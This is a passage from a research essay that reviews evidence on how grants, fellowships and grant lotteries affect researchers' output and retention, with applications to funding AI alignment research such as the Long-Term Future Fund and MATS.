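| Average score | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Across all 24 people, the near misses and the narrow wins both average 5 citations, as expected when the grant has no effect. Among the ten who reapplied, the near misses average 9 and the narrow wins 5. A researcher who saw only those ten might conclude that rejection had nearly doubled people's citations.

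Conservative removal would not fix this. Six winners but only four near misses reapplied, so the researcher deletes the two winners with the lowest scores. That leaves two winners with a 9 and two with a 5, for an average of 7. The near misses still average 2 points higher, and none of that gap is real.

The deletion fails because it can only remove winners who reapplied. The other two winners with a 9 didn't reapply, so they are missing from the data, but they would have reapplied if they had lost. If all four winners with a 9 had reapplied, along with two of those with a 5, deleting the lowest two would have left four people with a 9 and no gap. Conservative removal therefore works only if everyone who would reapply after losing would also reapply after winning.

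That might not be true, because a successful winner may still be living on the first grant or, as is common in alignment, may have moved into a salaried job. The same problem could affect comparisons of alignment fellows accepted on their second attempt with those accepted on their first.

Traag and colleagues also ran a simulation in which only an applicant's underlying quality affected citations. They let a random 20% of the winners reapply, along with the most cited 10% of the losers. The near misses who reapplied then looked better than the narrow winners, even though rejection had not improved their work.

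### What the replication leaves open

The simulation shows that collider bias can produce a setback effect, but it doesn't show that this bias produced the one at the NIH. The replication's data contain some signs of it. Among borderline applicants who later reapplied, the near misses already had slightly higher citation scores than the narrow winners before the first decision (4.79 compared with 4.24). Rejection cannot have caused that difference, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

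Wang and colleagues found no such difference among the people who stayed active at the NIH. This eases the concern about selection on earlier records, but it doesn't rule out selection on what happened after the grant decision. Someone who narrowly missed a grant and whose next paper did well would have had more reason to reapply, and that paper would then have counted as evidence that rejection had improved their work. The team also reports the same result when it counted anyone still publishing as active, which makes reapplying a less complete explanation, though people who stopped publishing are still missing.

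The replication's comparison of all applicants has a milder version of this problem. Applicants who left research and published nothing more have no average citation score, so they don't lower their group's average. Traag and colleagues' statistical model of the whole dataset doesn't settle the matter either, because funding raises later citations under their main assumptions but lowers them if they assume that citations track quality more closely.

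One of the eLife reviewers suggested instead that many early-career awards require the winner to start a new line of research, which may take years to attract citations. The NIH data give this explanation little support, because papers by the narrow winners did no better in years six to ten than in the first five.

To settle this question, someone would need to follow every borderline applicant, whether or not they reapplied, and count each person's highly cited papers, entering a zero for those who left and published nothing. Traag and colleagues couldn't do this because the funders, for privacy reasons, shared only totals and averages. On present evidence, I would not assume that a narrow rejection improves anyone's research, though I am more confident that it makes some people stop applying.

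Alignment funders have even more reason to be cautious. The NIH applicants had years of training and were ready to lead their own projects, while many people applying for small alignment grants have yet to produce any research. Citations are also a worse measure in alignment, where much of the work appears in blog posts and technical reports that citation databases may not cover.

### How many papers does a grant add?

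Among the grants studied by comparing the later output of winners and losers, the NIH's postdoctoral fellowships are probably the closest in size to alignment grants. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all applications for these fellowships from 1980 to 2000. It found that a fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. A regression discontinuity and an ordinary regression gave similar estimates, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on applicants near the cutoff being unusual.

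Jacob and Lefgren's other 2011 article is about R01 grants, worth roughly $1.7 million each. These also added about one publication in five years, but this was an increase of only 7% because R01 applicants publish much more than postdocs do. Their explanation is that researchers who lose an R01 often find other funding and continue their research. If so, the estimate understates the effect of having any funding at all.

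Although an R01 costs about 35 times as much as one of the fellowships, Jacob and Lefgren did not show that small grants are a cheaper way to get papers, because they did not compare a small grant with a large one for the same kind of researcher. A postdoc also depends on a lab funded by someone else's grant, quite possibly an R01, so the fellowship alone did not pay for the extra paper.

The difference in scale also limits what we can learn about alignment from R01 studies. The average R01 in Wang and colleagues' sample was nearly 40 times as large as the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant in 2022–23, and an R01 supports a lab with staff and equipment, not just one person.

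Europe's largest competitive grants appear to make even less difference near the funding line. In *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023) studied 6,777 applications made between 2007 and 2013 to the European Research Council (ERC), which offers five-year grants to early-career and established researchers. Up to nine years later, narrow winners had not published significantly more papers than narrow losers, overall or in leading journals, and their work was not cited significantly more.

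Early-career grants in physics were the only grants that seemed to increase the number of publications. But Ghirelli and colleagues tested several outcomes for each of 22 combinations of field and grant type, so an isolated positive result could easily be luck.

The narrow losers seem to have found other money here too. Winners acknowledged more European Union grants in their later papers, but not more grants in total. This measure is rough because it includes co-authors' grants and doesn't account for the size of each grant. Ghirelli and colleagues also removed 720 applications from losers who later won an ERC grant. This took some of the most successful people out of the losing group, which should have made winning look more valuable. They still found no significant effect on output.

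Applicants well above the funding line may benefit more. Ghirelli and colleagues also compared how output changed over time for winners and for the better-ranked losers. The top-ranked winners went on to publish more papers, including more in leading journals, but the lower-ranked winners did not. Most of the gains took seven years or more to appear. This method assumes that winners and losers would have followed similar paths without the grant, and it also leaves out the losers who later won, so I trust it less than the comparison near the line. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude from studies of borderline applicants that grants do nothing for the strongest ones.

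The gains were concentrated in chemistry, medicine, the earth and space sciences, and some social sciences. Ghirelli and colleagues point out that research in these fields needs expensive labs or fieldwork. By the same reasoning, a grant that pays for computing might do more for an alignment researcher who runs experiments than for one who works on theory, but none of these studies tested that.

### When there is nowhere else to apply

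Grants seem to have larger effects where there is little other money. Ghirelli and colleagues describe a study by Ganguli (2017) of cash grants to individual scientists in the former Soviet Union when they had almost no other research funding. Ganguli compared scientists on either side of the eligibility rules. The grants led to about two extra publications in three years, kept people in science for longer and made them less likely to emigrate.

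In Chile, where one national fund provided almost all research funding, a grant added about two publications but did not increase citations per article. In Argentina, a grant added about one publication in five years, with a stronger effect for younger scientists. Among American economists, National Science Foundation grants had no effect on later publications, except for a slight benefit to younger economists. Younger researchers may benefit more because they probably have fewer other ways to pay for their work.

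Young researchers do not always benefit from winning a grant. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners and losers of a Russian award for young medical researchers. After adjusting for applicants' earlier publications, it found no effect on how many articles they later published.

An alignment researcher looking for money in 2018 may have been in a situation more like that of Ganguli's scientists than that of an R01 applicant, because few funders would consider the work. There are more funders now, so any single decision probably matters less, even if money matters as much as ever to someone who can't get it anywhere.

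### Bigger grants or longer ones?

Jacob and Lefgren, like Ghirelli and colleagues, compared having a particular grant with not having it. A funder with a fixed budget also has to decide how large each grant should be. *Big Science vs. Little Science* examines grant size using Canadian data on operating grants, which pay for the costs of running research. Researchers with larger grants had more impact, but grant size explained at most 28% of the differences in their impact.

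Funders tend to give more to people with strong records, so even this weak relationship probably overstates what the extra money achieved. Impact may not rise with funding below about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, though there were too few data to be sure. Many alignment grants fall near that range but pay for different things. A salaried professor might spend $20,000 on equipment or a student's time, while an independent researcher might use it to cover rent for long enough to finish a project.

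The evidence on grant length comes from much larger awards. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity. The institute chooses people rather than projects, usually supports them for five years and typically renews them at least once. The first review is lenient, and anyone the institute drops gets two more years of money while looking for other funding. NIH grants, by contrast, typically last three to five years, require detailed plans and are hard to renew after a failure.

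Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH funding. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators. Howard Hughes support increased the number of papers by 39% and the number in the top 1% for citations by 96%. The investigators also took up newer topics and changed direction more than the prize winners did.

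The investigators also had 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations, after adjusting for age, than their least cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues see this as a sign of more risk-taking. But flops rose slightly less than total output, so the typical paper was no more likely to flop than before. The rise in top papers is more convincing because it was much larger than the rise in output.

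It isn't clear that the longer horizon caused any of this. Howard Hughes investigators also had generous budgets, useful feedback and the institute's prestige, which could attract better students and more citations. Azoulay and colleagues had no information on the runners-up, so they couldn't compare scientists just above and just below the funding cutoff, and the institute may have spotted promise that didn't show up in their data. Its investigators were already very successful and often close to tenure.

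Short grants don't always prevent risky work. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter specific genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put most of the grant into it anyway, had good evidence that it worked within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. Capecchi said that failure would have ended the funding. Someone on a six-month stipend would have had far less time to produce that evidence.

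The two lines of evidence support different conclusions. One eLife reviewer cited the Canadian results on grant size and suggested that funders spread their money across more people, perhaps by shortening five-year fellowships to four. The same reviewer noted that people would then spend more time applying and have less security. With $120,000, an alignment fund could support four people for six months each or one person for two years, but none of these studies tested a choice like that.

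## What have grant lotteries shown?

A grant lottery picks winners by chance, while studies of applicants near a funding line can only assume that chance decided who won. Most funders that draw lots run a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals, and sometimes fund the best outright, before a draw decides among the rest. Supporters argue that reviewers can't reliably rank proposals of similar quality, and that a draw makes the effect of a grant easier to measure.

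New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major government funder to award grants by lottery. Since 2013 it has done so for its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) over up to two years for unusually risky health research. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Applicants submit six pages, which the panel reads without their names. Three panel members each vote on whether the idea is viable and could transform its field, and applications with at least two yes votes enter the draw. Staff then give each one a random number in Excel and fund from the smallest number upwards until the money runs out. The council tells unsuccessful applicants whether the panel rejected them or they qualified but were not drawn.

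The panels do most of the choosing, and between 2013 and 2019 they rejected 308 of 394 applications. Of the 86 that entered the lottery, 56 won funding and 30 did not. Fourteen of those 30 were from the first round. In 2016 and 2018 there was enough money to fund every application in the pool, so none lost by chance.

### Can reviewers rank proposals that are close?

Lottery supporters most often cite *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* by Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018). The researchers recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement about which applications were better. Reviewers also differed in how they turned the same number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each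 reviewer was consistent from one application to the next. Scores therefore depended more on the reviewer than on the application's content.

All 25 applications had already won NIH funding, however, as Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out. They came from roughly the top 18%. This matters because of how statisticians measure agreement:

reliability = variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance from everything else)

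Suppose the quality of proposals has a variance of 1.5 and reviewers' errors add a variance of 1 (invented figures). The reliability is then 0.6. If a researcher keeps only the best proposals, whose quality has a variance of just 0.1, the reliability falls to 0.09, even though the reviewers' errors haven't changed. Erosheva and colleagues estimated reliability at above 0.6 in two sets of applications, one of 72 and one of 2,076, that covered the whole range of quality.

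The two studies are compatible. Reviewers can separate good proposals from bad ones but struggle to rank the good ones. A partial lottery roughly matches this, with reviewers screening out the bad proposals and a random draw choosing among the rest.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger study, suggests that better reviewers would not solve the problem. It analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, so removing the harshest and the most generous would change little. Adding reviewers does help, but it requires a lot of reading for a $35,000 grant. In earlier studies, the reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. At those levels, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers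 per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

Agreement among reviewers is useful only if their scores also predict good work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a reanalysis of NIH grants in which scores identified the top 2% but had almost no predictive value from there to the 20th percentile, the range where the NIH's funding line usually falls. But such studies have results only for funded projects, so they can't show whether reviewers were right about the ones they rejected.

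Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, avoided this problem by using papers that a major AI conference had rejected. Such papers often appear elsewhere, so they still collect citations. Wang compared several ways of picking extra papers from 10,625 rejections. The papers with the highest average scores collected more citations than papers drawn at random. They also beat papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, by 7.75 percentile points when the extra places equalled 10% of that year's acceptances.

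So scores are still somewhat informative below the acceptance cutoff, at least in AI research. This counts less against partial lotteries than it seems to, because Wang's draw included every rejected paper, even the hopeless ones that a funder would screen out first. The reviewers were also judging finished papers, which are presumably easier to assess than plans. Citations could be verified for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

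### Which proposals should go into the draw?

The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only among proposals near the funding line. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, developed a method for deciding which ones those are. Their statistical model treats each score as the sum of an overall average, the proposal's true quality, the reviewer's strictness and random error. From this they estimate the probability that any one proposal is better than any other, and then give each proposal an expected rank:

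expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the probability that the other one is better

Suppose a funder has three proposals, A, B and C, and money for two. B has a 20% chance of being better than A, and C has a 10% chance of being better than A and a 45% chance of being better than B. A's expected rank is 1 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.30. B's is 1 + 0.80 + 0.45 = 2.25, and C's is 1 + 0.90 + 0.55 = 2.45. B is the last proposal the funder can afford, so the provisional funding line is at 2.25.

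The method then puts a range around each rank that has a 50% chance of containing the true rank. Any proposal whose range crosses the line goes into the draw. Here B and C would probably go into the draw, while A would get funding outright unless its range also reached 2.25.

Heyard and colleagues tried the method on a February 2020 round of fellowships that send recent PhDs abroad for two years. In three of the five panels, it separated the proposals to fund from the rest without a draw. In medicine, it would have funded five proposals outright and drawn two more from the next four. In science and engineering, it would have funded four outright and drawn two more from the next four. Chance would have decided 4 of the 32 fellowships. The 50% range was a political choice to keep the draws small, and a wider range would have put more proposals into them.

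Keeping the draw small answers the common objection that lotteries are unfair to the best applicant. Many funders, including the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and New Zealand's council, draw from everyone above a quality threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a proposal can then lose to one that is clearly weaker. Ten of the New Zealand applicants whom Liu and colleagues surveyed suggested that, for other types of grant, funders should fund the standout applications first and draw lots for the rest.

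Limiting the draw to applicants near the funding line is fairer, but the funder learns less from it. Only 8 of the 79 proposals the Swiss panels discussed would have entered a draw, far too few to estimate the effect of a fellowship. Any estimate would also apply only to applicants near the line, as with a regression discontinuity. A draw among everyone above a threshold produces a larger comparison group and includes some of the strongest applicants.

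### What New Zealand learned about output

*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used the Explorer Grant draw as a randomised trial and followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers and collected citations at 1.06 times the rate, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

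With so few people, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The 95% interval for publications runs from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grant might have cut output by 33% or raised it by 39%. That range includes both no effect and the 20% increase that Jacob and Lefgren found for NIH postdoctoral fellowships. In an account by Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre (HERC), Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive but an important proof of concept.

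Applicants who lost the lottery could apply again in a later round, and some may have found other money, so the comparison probably understates the effect of having funding. This appears to be the only grant lottery with a published estimate of its effect on output. No grant lottery seems to have a published estimate of its effect on careers, including whether people stay in research.

The Volkswagen Foundation has used draws for years to help choose which unconventional ideas to fund. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) describe its draw as a tie-breaker that comes after reviewers have assessed the applications. This example shows that a private foundation can run such a scheme, but not how the grants affected the people who won them.

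### The British Academy's small grants

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, runs the established lottery whose grants are closest in size to many alignment grants. Its Small Research Grants pay up to £10,000 for up to two years. Since 2022, the academy's fellows have checked each application against a quality threshold, and a random draw has determined which of those that pass are funded.

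About 600 people applied to the scheme per round before the British Academy introduced the lottery, and more than 1,100 applied in the latest round, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Other things changed over those years too, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery. Applicant numbers rose in every demographic group they examined, and rose disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers.

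Winners changed as well, but mostly because the applicants had.

| Asian or Asian British researchers | Before the lottery | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applications | 13% | 19% |
| Share of awards | 11% | 17% |
| Share of awards ÷ share of applications | 0.85 | 0.89 |

If the applicant pool had changed but these applicants' relative success rate had not, their share of awards would have reached about 16%. The draw itself, or changes in the screening before it, accounts for at most about one percentage point of the increase. Earlier figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) suggest a larger role for the new process. The non-white share of applications rose from 25% to 35%, while the non-white share of winners rose from 19% to 34%.

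Geography changed less. Researchers who were independent or based outside Oxford, Cambridge and London won 87% of awards, up from 85%.

These results show who applies for grants and who gets them, but not whether a grant keeps anyone in research, because a first-time applicant may already have a permanent job and intend to stay. If an alignment fund doubled its applicants by announcing a lottery, it would learn something about its reputation but not whether its grants keep people in the field.

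The British Academy has extended its lottery trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to see what two-year grants produce. For the round that closed in November 2025, the *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025) gives 15 April 2026 as the deadline for results and 31 August as the latest start date, so some grants could run until the summer of 2028. Although the draw itself takes moments, applicants could wait more than five months for the result, which is a serious problem for anyone living from one grant to the next.

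The data should eventually be much more informative than New Zealand's. SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age* gives a success rate of 27% on about 900 applications a round. If 60% pass the threshold, as the academy reports, about 540 enter each draw and about 240 win. Six rounds at that rate would produce about 1,450 wins and 1,800 losses. This sample would be about large enough to detect a 5-point difference in retention, although some people will have entered more than once.

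Someone would still have to record who left research. Cambridge Econometrics' *Small Research Grants Technical Report* measures the scheme's benefits partly by the later funding that grantees win. Later funding has the same weaknesses as a measure of retention here that it has in the studies of the Matthew effect.

Applicants must also work at postdoctoral level or have equivalent experience, so most have already spent years in research, while many applicants for alignment grants are just starting. The academy's independent researchers, who have no university supporting them, might be the most useful group to follow. More than 40 of them had won awards by January 2025, but that is too few for a separate estimate.

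### How much effort does competition waste?

Competing for grants uses up research time even when reviewers choose well. In one survey of leading American universities, academics spent 19% of their available research time writing proposals. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) argue in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* that this wasted effort can be comparable in value to all the research the grants fund.

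Gross and Bergstrom's model is easiest to follow when reviewers never make mistakes. Each project has a scientific value of up to 100, and the funder can fund the top 15%. Under their illustrative assumptions, the cutoff falls at a value of 71. Someone with a project worth 70 would give up almost 70 units of other research to win. To stay ahead, the winners have to write proposals so strong that matching them wouldn't be worth this person's effort. The weakest winner therefore wastes effort worth the whole grant. Better ideas are easier to write up well, so a winner with a project worth 90 wastes only 56 units.

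In a lottery, people compete only to get into the draw. If the top 45% qualify, the cutoff drops to 50, and a proposal needs to be only good enough to clear it. Each entrant also has just a one-in-three chance of winning, which makes it worth investing less. Applying the same illustrative assumptions throughout gives these averages per funded project, rounded to whole numbers:

| | Value of the research | Effort wasted | Net gain |
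|---|---|---|---|
| Competition: fund the top 15% | 81 | 63 | 18 |
| Lottery: draw a third of the top 45% | 66 | 38 | 28 |
| Competition, if winning also brings prestige worth 25 | 81 | 85 | −4 |
| Lottery, if winning also brings prestige worth 25 | 66 | 58 | 9 |

The lottery funds worse projects than the competition does, but it does more good overall because it wastes less research time. In the third row, science would be better off without the competition, because applicants spend research time to win prestige that benefits only themselves.

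Gross and Bergstrom chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data, so the sizes mean little. Reviewers' mistakes also reduce waste in a competition, because applicants have less reason to polish a proposal when the result is partly luck. More generally, a competition becomes less efficient as grants become scarce relative to good projects. The efficiency of a lottery depends on how many people qualify for the draw, not on how many win.

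Critics object that a lottery weakens the incentive to write a good proposal. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a lottery saves effort for that same reason, but the model assumes that applicants recover only a third of their effort by sharpening their ideas. The true share may be higher. A study of a Swiss funding programme, which its researchers describe in Social Science Space, reported that applying for a grant raised people's publication rates whether or not they won, though the applicants may have been about to publish more anyway.

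Lotteries have not clearly reduced the work of applying. In New Zealand, 75% of survey respondents said the draw made no difference to how long they spent on their application, and only 16% said they spent less time. The median time spent was ten days. This is only weak evidence against the theory that a lower bar saves effort, because the draw had lowered the bar only slightly. Only 22% of applications got past the panel and 14% won, so applicants still had to write nearly as well as in an ordinary competition. The British Academy's 60% pass rate should save each applicant more effort, but almost twice as many people applied, so the total effort could still have risen.

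One German scheme saves more by holding the draw before reviewing full proposals. The Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, which funds new approaches to university teaching, asked applicants in 2024 for an outline of at most 1,500 characters. It received 6,033 outlines and drew 500, and those applicants could then write full proposals. Reviewers chose 152 projects. Luebber and colleagues estimate that everyone's time cost €4.19 million, about 8% of the €50 million budget, and that an ordinary competition would have cost €13.13 million. The second figure is less certain because it depends on what applicants said they would have done without a lottery.

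Among applicants, 49.6% preferred a lottery held before review and 47.8% preferred an ordinary competition. They liked the lottery's lighter workload, but most thought conventional review was fairer and would fund better projects. In New Zealand, where review comes first, 63% of respondents accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it. Winners were more likely to approve (78%) than people the panel had rejected (44%). They were also much more likely to answer the survey, which may have raised the overall approval figure. But applicants in the 2019 round answered before they knew the result, and 37 of 50 were in favour.

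How much time a lottery would save applicants to alignment funders depends on how long an application takes. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 30% of applications in 2022–23. If each application had taken ten days, applicants would have spent about 33 days writing for every grant awarded, a large part of the time a four-month stipend covers. With one-day applications, they would have spent about three days per grant, and a lottery would have saved little time.

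The effect of lotteries on prestige is harder to assess. Gross and Bergstrom would welcome a lottery that made grants less prestigious, because universities might then stop judging academics by the grants they win. But for a newcomer to alignment, a first grant may be the only evidence of ability they can show an employer. A draw would weaken that evidence for winners, though losers could say they had passed the quality test. Hetan Shah, the British Academy's chief executive, told Times Higher Education that early-career academics who lost the draw felt more comfortable reporting back to their departments for this reason. If discouragement is why so many applicants who narrowly miss out never apply again, this might keep some of them trying. Shah's evidence was anecdotal, and the academy has not published how often people who lose the draw reapply.

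## Who stays in alignment research after a grant or fellowship?

No alignment funder seems to have published results from a funding lottery or compared applicants who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly won one. The evidence on alignment grantees consists of a review of one fund's early grants, some outcomes that fund chose to describe, and several counts of former fellows. In most of these counts, about 80% were still in the field. The counts show roughly where people ended up, but not where they would have been without the money.

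### What became of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees

The most systematic review of small alignment grants dates from 2021, when Sempere rated 23 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The grantees had at least two years to produce something before the review. For each grant, Sempere quickly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum (the last two are discussion sites where alignment researchers often post their work) and judged how the project had gone.

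| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six projects with unknown outcomes also went well, the share would be 74%. These six grants were larger than the rest, averaging $48,000 compared with $30,000, so the range is wider when measured in money, from 41% to 76%. Sempere followed up on some of the grantees with no online record of their work and found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Another five grants, worth $195,000, went unrated because of a perceived conflict of interest.

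These ratings measure how projects went, not whether people stayed in alignment research. Someone whose project failed may still work in alignment, and some of the successful projects were not research. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. A separate $50,000 grant kept a community centre in Moscow open until 2020, after which it supported itself.

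Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do were much more successful. Perhaps people start the work unpaid, show that they can do it, and get paid later. If so, the fund's best grantees were also the people most likely to have kept working without a grant, at least for a while.

The fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, gives a later set of outcomes. The fund paid out 141 grants in that period, and Zhang chose seven (5%) to write up because they seemed interesting and showed the range of the fund's work. She chose them partly to help donors decide whether to give, so they can't be treated as representative of the rest.

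Individual cases still show what a grant can change. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford and reported doing research instead of part-time jobs, finishing in March instead of June, and getting into four of six PhD programmes. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 for computing, which paid for his first technical project in AI safety and led to a published paper. But Mukobi had already started and led Stanford's alignment group, and Clymer had already worked on building up the field. Both would quite likely have stayed without the grants, which may have had more effect on how fast they progressed and what they worked on.

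Logan Smith received small grants of $40,000 every six months for two years, about $160,000 in total. Smith and others worked on sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's activity into parts that people can interpret. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to do this work, but gave no names or numbers.

Many people get both a grant and a fellowship, which makes it hard to credit either with keeping them in the field. At least a dozen of the grants that Zhang and colleagues list paid for work that people had begun at MATS or were doing there. If those people stayed, they count as successes for both the fund and the fellowship.

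Marius Hobbhahn, whose nine-month stipend the ARM Fund lists, is one of these overlapping cases. Hobbhahn now runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving asked Hobbhahn and others what had shaped their careers. Hobbhahn said that personal grants had settled worries about money and job security, and that having somebody bet on the work was motivating, but also that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

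The same article reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The foundation asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without suggesting answers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Open Philanthropy got 14 mentions, some of which may refer to grants. The Long-Term Future Fund isn't in the published list, which includes influences named by as few as five people.

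This is weak evidence that small grants rarely decide a career. The foundation found respondents partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and people may not think of rent money as an "influence" even if they could not have continued without it. Like the foundation's 2020 survey, this one was unlikely to include people who had left the field. Nobody seems to have published the share of small-grant recipients who still work in alignment a few years later.

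### Why several counts of fellows come out near 80%

Fellowships have kept better records. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid 2024, and a separate MATS follow-up covers people who stayed on for an extension that spring. MATS gave a newer figure for all its alumni when it advertised its summer 2026 programme. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS. The table grades how well each of these four figures measures retention, but none of them shows that a programme caused anyone to stay.

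| Source | People behind the figure | Share in the field | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey, 2024 | 72 who replied, 46% of those eligible | 78% | Fair: clear categories, but most people did not reply |
| MATS extension follow-up, 2024 | Apparently 18 | 61% full-time, 22% partly | Fair: detailed, but small and within five months |
| MATS recruitment post, 2026 | Not stated | About 80% | Poor: no method or date of measurement |
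| Clay | 647 profiles | About 80% | Poor: quick judgement, no fixed definition |

The 78% in the 2024 survey is made up of the 49% of respondents who had a job or internship in alignment and the 29% who did alignment research independently. Independent researchers often need another grant within months, so their place in the field is less secure than that of people with jobs. A small grant can keep someone in research for six months but also put them off living on grants. One respondent, after years of applying for AI safety jobs, wrote that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me".

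In the extension follow-up, 61% of the group worked full-time on AI safety by December 2024, 22% did some safety-related work, and 17% had found no job. Retention was 61%, or 83% if part-time and loosely related work counts. The percentages fit a group of 18 people. Most of the group had aimed to work at one of the companies building the most advanced models, but MATS found no clear case of someone getting a job there.

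The 2026 figure is for "AI safety/security", a broader category than the survey's "alignment". It also covers a programme that had grown to 446 fellows, many of them recent. About three-quarters of fellows now receive a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so a recent fellow could count as working in the field while still funded by the programme.

Clay's data set has a similar problem because it includes people who were still in a fellowship. Another 72 people, 11% of the total, did a second fellowship. Clay found this inefficient, but a commenter thought it natural that some people need six months to change careers and others three. Either way, people in a second fellowship have not yet shown that they can find work in the field.

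Clay used AI tools to extract the career data, then judged by eye who worked in AI safety, and called the result a rough indication. A third of the profiles are of MATS fellows, so the result isn't independent confirmation of the MATS figure. About another third are of people from policy and journalism fellowships, which train people for different jobs. The LinkedIn data also leave out anyone who didn't list the fellowship, and people who left the field have less reason to list it.

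A more recent MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, is even harder to use. In an unsigned analysis of 106 responses, the cohort table implies that about 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a leading AI company. Either these categories overlap heavily or the coding is wrong. The written summary gives 50% to over 80% for safety organisations, which does not match the table.

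### How far could missing replies move the figure?

MATS published its response rate in 2024, so it is possible to work out how wrong the 78% could be. The true figure depends on the 54% of alumni who did not reply:

true retention = 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × retention among those who did not reply

Of roughly 157 alumni, about 56 had definitely stayed in alignment and about 85 did not answer the survey. True retention was therefore between 36%, if none of the nonrespondents still worked in alignment, and 90%, if all of them did.

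It is unlikely that everyone who did not reply stayed in the field, or that everyone left. If half of them had stayed, overall retention would have been 63%. People who leave a field probably care less about answering its surveys, but someone with a demanding job at an AI company might also ignore the email. Surveying more cohorts would not narrow the range of possible retention rates unless a larger share of people replied.

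MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where every alumnus worked, mostly from public information. The recruitment post gives no source for the newer 80% figure. If it comes from that search, missing replies would affect it much less, and it would deserve a better grade.

The survey's most direct questions about cause have the same gap, and they also rely on alumni guessing what would have happened without MATS. Among the alumni who replied, 78% (coincidentally the same percentage) thought that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Because the two answers are combined, the figure doesn't show how many alumni chose "probably" rather than the weaker "possibly". Alumni whose papers depended on MATS might also have had careers in alignment research without it.

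### An audit of 17 programmes

Other programmes publish less than MATS. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) checked 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and the Anthropic Fellows programme. None had published any comparison group, whether rejected applicants, matched controls or people assigned at random. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave its full cost per outcome. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

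Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programmes. The audit used AI to find the published figures and checked each one against the live page. It covers only what programmes have published, mostly about fellowships and courses rather than small grants. The evidence on grants is unlikely to be better, because programmes have staff who stay in touch with their alumni and a fund with part-time managers may not.

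Some of the most impressive figures come from the least careful sources. LASR Labs, a London research programme, reports only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. That figure doesn't measure retention, because it would count someone who took a safety job and quit after a month. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy, gives its figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact states that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define those roles or give the number of graduates.

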